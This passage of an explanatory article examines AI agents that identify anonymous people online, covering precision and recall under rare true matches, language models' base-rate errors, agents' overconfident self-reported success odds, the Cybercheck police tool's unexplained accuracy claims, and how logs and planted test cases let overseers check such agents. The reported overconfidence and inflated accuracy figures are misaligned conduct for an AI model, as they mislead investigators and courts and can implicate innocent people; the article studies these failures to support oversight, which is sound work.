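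In another test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews and named 11. The researchers had no list of correct answers, so they compared each interview with the named scientist's public profile. They found contradictions in two cases and counted the other nine as correct. Nine is a reasonable estimate, but a wrong candidate who resembled the right one closely enough could pass the same check.

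### What stricter abstention costs

Lermen and colleagues built a separate pipeline that searches a fixed pool and scores its confidence in each match. As in a face search, the operator can set a threshold, and the pipeline returns no match that scores below it. In one test, it matched Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones in a pool of 10,000 profiles. Recall was 67% when the researchers set precision at 90%, and 38% when they set it at 99%.

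Larger pools also reduce recall if precision stays the same. Extrapolating from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall at 90% precision would be about 35% in a pool of a million. They call this a coarse estimate, since a million is a hundred times the largest pool in that test. When they matched LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts, they measured a fall in recall from 68% in a pool of 1,000 to 55% in a pool of 89,000.

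They then added 5,000 people who had no true match in the pool and used them to calculate how the pipeline would perform when true matches are rare. Even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a true match, a slightly simpler version of the pipeline would still find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision. This suggests that a cautious system can be trustworthy even when almost none of the people it searches for have a true match.

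But 5,000 people are too few to establish that. In 10 million searches, 1,000 people would have a match and the pipeline would find 90 of them. For 90% precision, it could name a match for only 10 of the other 9,999,000 people, or about one in a million. At the setting used for this estimate, it must have named no matches for the 5,000, because a single one would have put the estimated precision at about 4%. With 95% confidence, zero out of 5,000 shows only that F is below about 6 in 10,000. The pipeline could therefore produce as many as 6,000 wrong names along with the 90 right ones, a precision of 1.5%. If 1 person in 10 had a match, the same test result would imply a precision of at least about 94%, leaving aside wrong names for people who do have a match.

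Similarity alone was a poor guide to whether a person had a true match, since people whose best candidates resembled them most closely were hardly more likely than others to have one. In the LinkedIn test, having a language model compare the profiles in detail raised recall at 99% precision from 4% to 45%.

The agent that searched the web had no equivalent setting for caution, so the researchers got only one precision figure and one recall figure from it. They also couldn't separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's.

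### Whether language models use base rates

An agent could avoid many wrong names by starting from a low enough prior. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that models, like people, do better when a problem gives counts instead of probabilities. *BASIL* (2025) cites research in which models departed further from Bayes's rule than people did when updating their estimates.

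*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports more than 5,000 trials with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did about as well as people on a base-rate problem but reasoned more rigidly. They also judged a hypothetical person harshly for giving the same kind of answer. A model reviewing an analyst's work might therefore object when the analyst uses a base rate correctly.

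Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, looked for the source of such errors by showing models the results of biased coin tosses. The models adjusted their predictions roughly as Bayes's rule requires, but they started from poor priors, and the tosses outweighed explicit statements about how biased the coin was. The study didn't test agents that search for people, but if the same pattern holds for them, telling an agent that only 1 account in 10 has a findable owner may make little difference once it has read about somebody who seems to fit.

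Newer models are much better at mathematics and would probably solve the medical problem that most of the Harvard staff and students got wrong, but that problem includes the base rate. An agent investigating an account has to estimate how many people could have written the posts and whether the author can be found at all, which is much harder than the arithmetic.

### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

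An agent's report may include a confidence level, such as "90% certain". Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents how likely they were to succeed at a task before, during and after working on it. The agents' estimates were too high at all three stages. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%, which overstates the odds of success by a factor of about 12.

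Estimates that agents made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than ones made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this may be because an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. In that study, stated confidence was higher than the success rate for all three methods tested. The confidence scores still helped rank answers by likelihood, but they needed adjusting against real results before they could be read as probabilities. The paper also cites a survey that found that an agent's confidence becomes more inflated as its working memory fills up, as it would in a long investigation.

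Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work. An investigator could ask for the strongest evidence that a candidate is the wrong person, ideally from an agent that had not chosen the candidate. If both agents run on the same model, they may still make the same mistake.

Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that state their confidence at each step and are rewarded for how well that confidence predicts the final outcome. This made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of whether it would succeed. But the training requires tasks with known outcomes, and the result may not carry over to a population with a different base rate. An agent trained only on people with findable identities could learn to state 90% confidence in the names it proposes, and keep doing so in a population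 where only 47% of those names are right.

Good calibration isn't enough either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping the user tell which answers are right. In the example where 10% of people are findable, an agent that attached "47%" to every name would be perfectly calibrated, but the user wouldn't know which names to investigate first.

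### Cybercheck

Police in the United States have already used Cybercheck, an automated investigation tool that gave precise accuracy figures and kept little record of its search. Global Intelligence, the Canadian company that sold it, said it could use public data to work out where a suspect had been. How it worked remains unclear, so it may have little in common with a modern AI agent. But, as an agent might, it gave police a finished case against a named person.

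Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that an investigator only had to enter basic details of a case and the rest was automatic. More than 700 algorithms supposedly gathered a person's email addresses and other identifiers into a "cyber profile" and found wireless networks that the profile had contacted. In a murder case in Akron, Ohio, the software searched 1.1 petabytes of data over 21 days and placed two men at the scene, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. Mosher said the conclusions were 98.2% accurate, but the court filing that reports this doesn't explain how he calculated the figure.

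In another trial, Mosher testified that only one of about 2,900 searches had given the wrong location for a person. He probably could not have known this, because about 1,900 of the searches were for past locations, and police would have had little reason to request one if they already knew where the suspect had been.

A clerical error gave Cybercheck something close to a real test. Akron police wanted to know whether Phillip Mendoza was at the scene of a fatal shooting on August 2, 2020, but an employee allegedly entered August 20. Cybercheck placed him there on August 20 with "93.13 percent accuracy". It later produced a second report with the correct date but the same time of day, devices and accuracy figure. Phone location data from Sprint and Google had not placed him there on the night of the shooting.

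If Cybercheck was as likely to place Mendoza at the scene on an unrelated date as on the date of the crime, its report had a likelihood ratio of 1. One case can't establish how often that happened. The company behind Cybercheck stands by both reports and says that people often return to a place with the same device. A forensics company hired to review the evidence questioned the system's accuracy and legitimacy because of the two reports, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. Prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence two days before a hearing on its reliability, and later withdrew it in three other cases. Mendoza pleaded guilty in 2024.

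In a Texas murder case, Cybercheck reported, with a claimed accuracy of 97.25%, that the suspect's profile had contacted a printer near the crime scene. By the time of a hearing, nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor withdrew the report, and a jury convicted the man without it.

Police who checked Cybercheck's claims had mixed results. An email provider told Ohio investigators that an email address in one report had never existed. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a home where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident of more than 20 years had never had one by that name. In another Aurora case, the detective had a stronger suspect than the man Cybercheck had named. The company's staff suggested that the two men had been driving around together, although one had allegedly shot at the other's house several times. But Aurora police said the tool had helped in two of their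 five cases.

Wired found one Cybercheck lead that was clearly correct. It placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, but a police sergeant in Illinois couldn't use it to get a search warrant because the report contained no supporting evidence. Mosher testified that Cybercheck used contradictory information to calculate its accuracy figures but didn't keep it because the full data would be too large to store. Without that information, wrong results were hard to disprove.

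Courts have not settled whether Cybercheck works. In two Akron murder trials, the defence did not challenge it, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. In Javion Rankin's case, a judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the algorithms and excluded the evidence when they said they couldn't obtain them. An appeals court reversed the exclusion in September 2024 (*STATE of Ohio, Appellant v. Javion D. RANKIN, Appellee*, FindLaw). It objected that the judge had run Google searches to test the report instead of applying the rules on disclosure, but it did not rule that Cybercheck was reliable.

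In New York, state police cited Cybercheck when they arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reports that they knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. Holley was already a suspect, partly because police thought his statements conflicted. His first trial ended without a verdict, and a second jury acquitted him in March 2026, after he had spent more than two years in jail. By then the Cybercheck evidence had been ruled out as unreliable, according to *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial* (Gomez, 2026). Some jurors thought he might have committed the murder but found "a lot of holes" in the case, according to *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026), so the acquittal doesn't show that Cybercheck named the wrong man.

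### What an agent's log should contain

Anyone overseeing an agent needs a log of the search as well as its conclusion.

| Entry | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The wording and time of every query, including failed ones, and the pages the agent opened | Whether the agent loosened its description |
| Candidates | Everyone considered, which details matched, conflicted or remained unknown, and why the agent rejected each person | Contrary evidence, and rivals who fit equally well |
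| Stopping rule | The limit set before the search, and any later change | Whether the agent stopped at the first fit |
| Planted cases | How often the agent named someone when no true match existed | The value of F |

The software that runs the agent's tools should automatically log the queries and pages, because a summary the agent writes afterwards may leave out searches that didn't support its conclusion. Web pages change, so the log should include a copy of each page the agent opened. This requires far less storage than keeping everything a search engine covers. The log should also list the facts the agent started with and any that investigators held back to test the hit.

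A good stopping rule lets the agent finish without naming anyone. It might also require the agent to examine, say, another 50 plausible candidates after the first good fit. That won't cover the whole population, but it can show when a description fits many people.

These records are easier to interpret when the agent searches a limited set of files. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* describes Longeye, a tool that helps Oklahoma City detectives get through recorded jail calls. Its founder says it relies entirely on the detective's own work. An overseer of such a tool can at least count the recordings.

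On the open web, even a perfect log can't show how many people the search engine passed over. Planted cases avoid this problem by measuring how often the whole search goes wrong, including comparisons that nobody saw. To create one, a tester can take a person whose identity is known and block every page that would reveal it. For a tool like Cybercheck, the tester could ask whether a suspect was at a crime scene on a night when he was in jail. Planted cases should be as hard as real ones, and the agent should be unable to tell them apart.

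The number of planted cases needed depends on how rare true matches are. The next table gives the lowest precision consistent, at 95% confidence, with an agent naming nobody in any planted case. It assumes that the agent finds half of the people who have a true match and never names the wrong person for them.

| Planted cases, all passed | If 1 in 10 people has a match | If 1 in 100 does | If 1 in 10,000 does |
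|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 63% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 89% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

A log also contains the names of innocent people whom the agent considered, so a leak could expose them to suspicion. Investigators should restrict who can read it, but they can't simply delete the rejected candidates, because a defendant may need to show that one of them fit just as well.

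At the $1 to $4 per search that Lermen and colleagues paid, a test with 1,000 planted cases would cost $1,000 to $4,000. That is less than the Cybercheck contracts and proposals described in the AI Incident Database, which ranged from $11,000 to $35,000.
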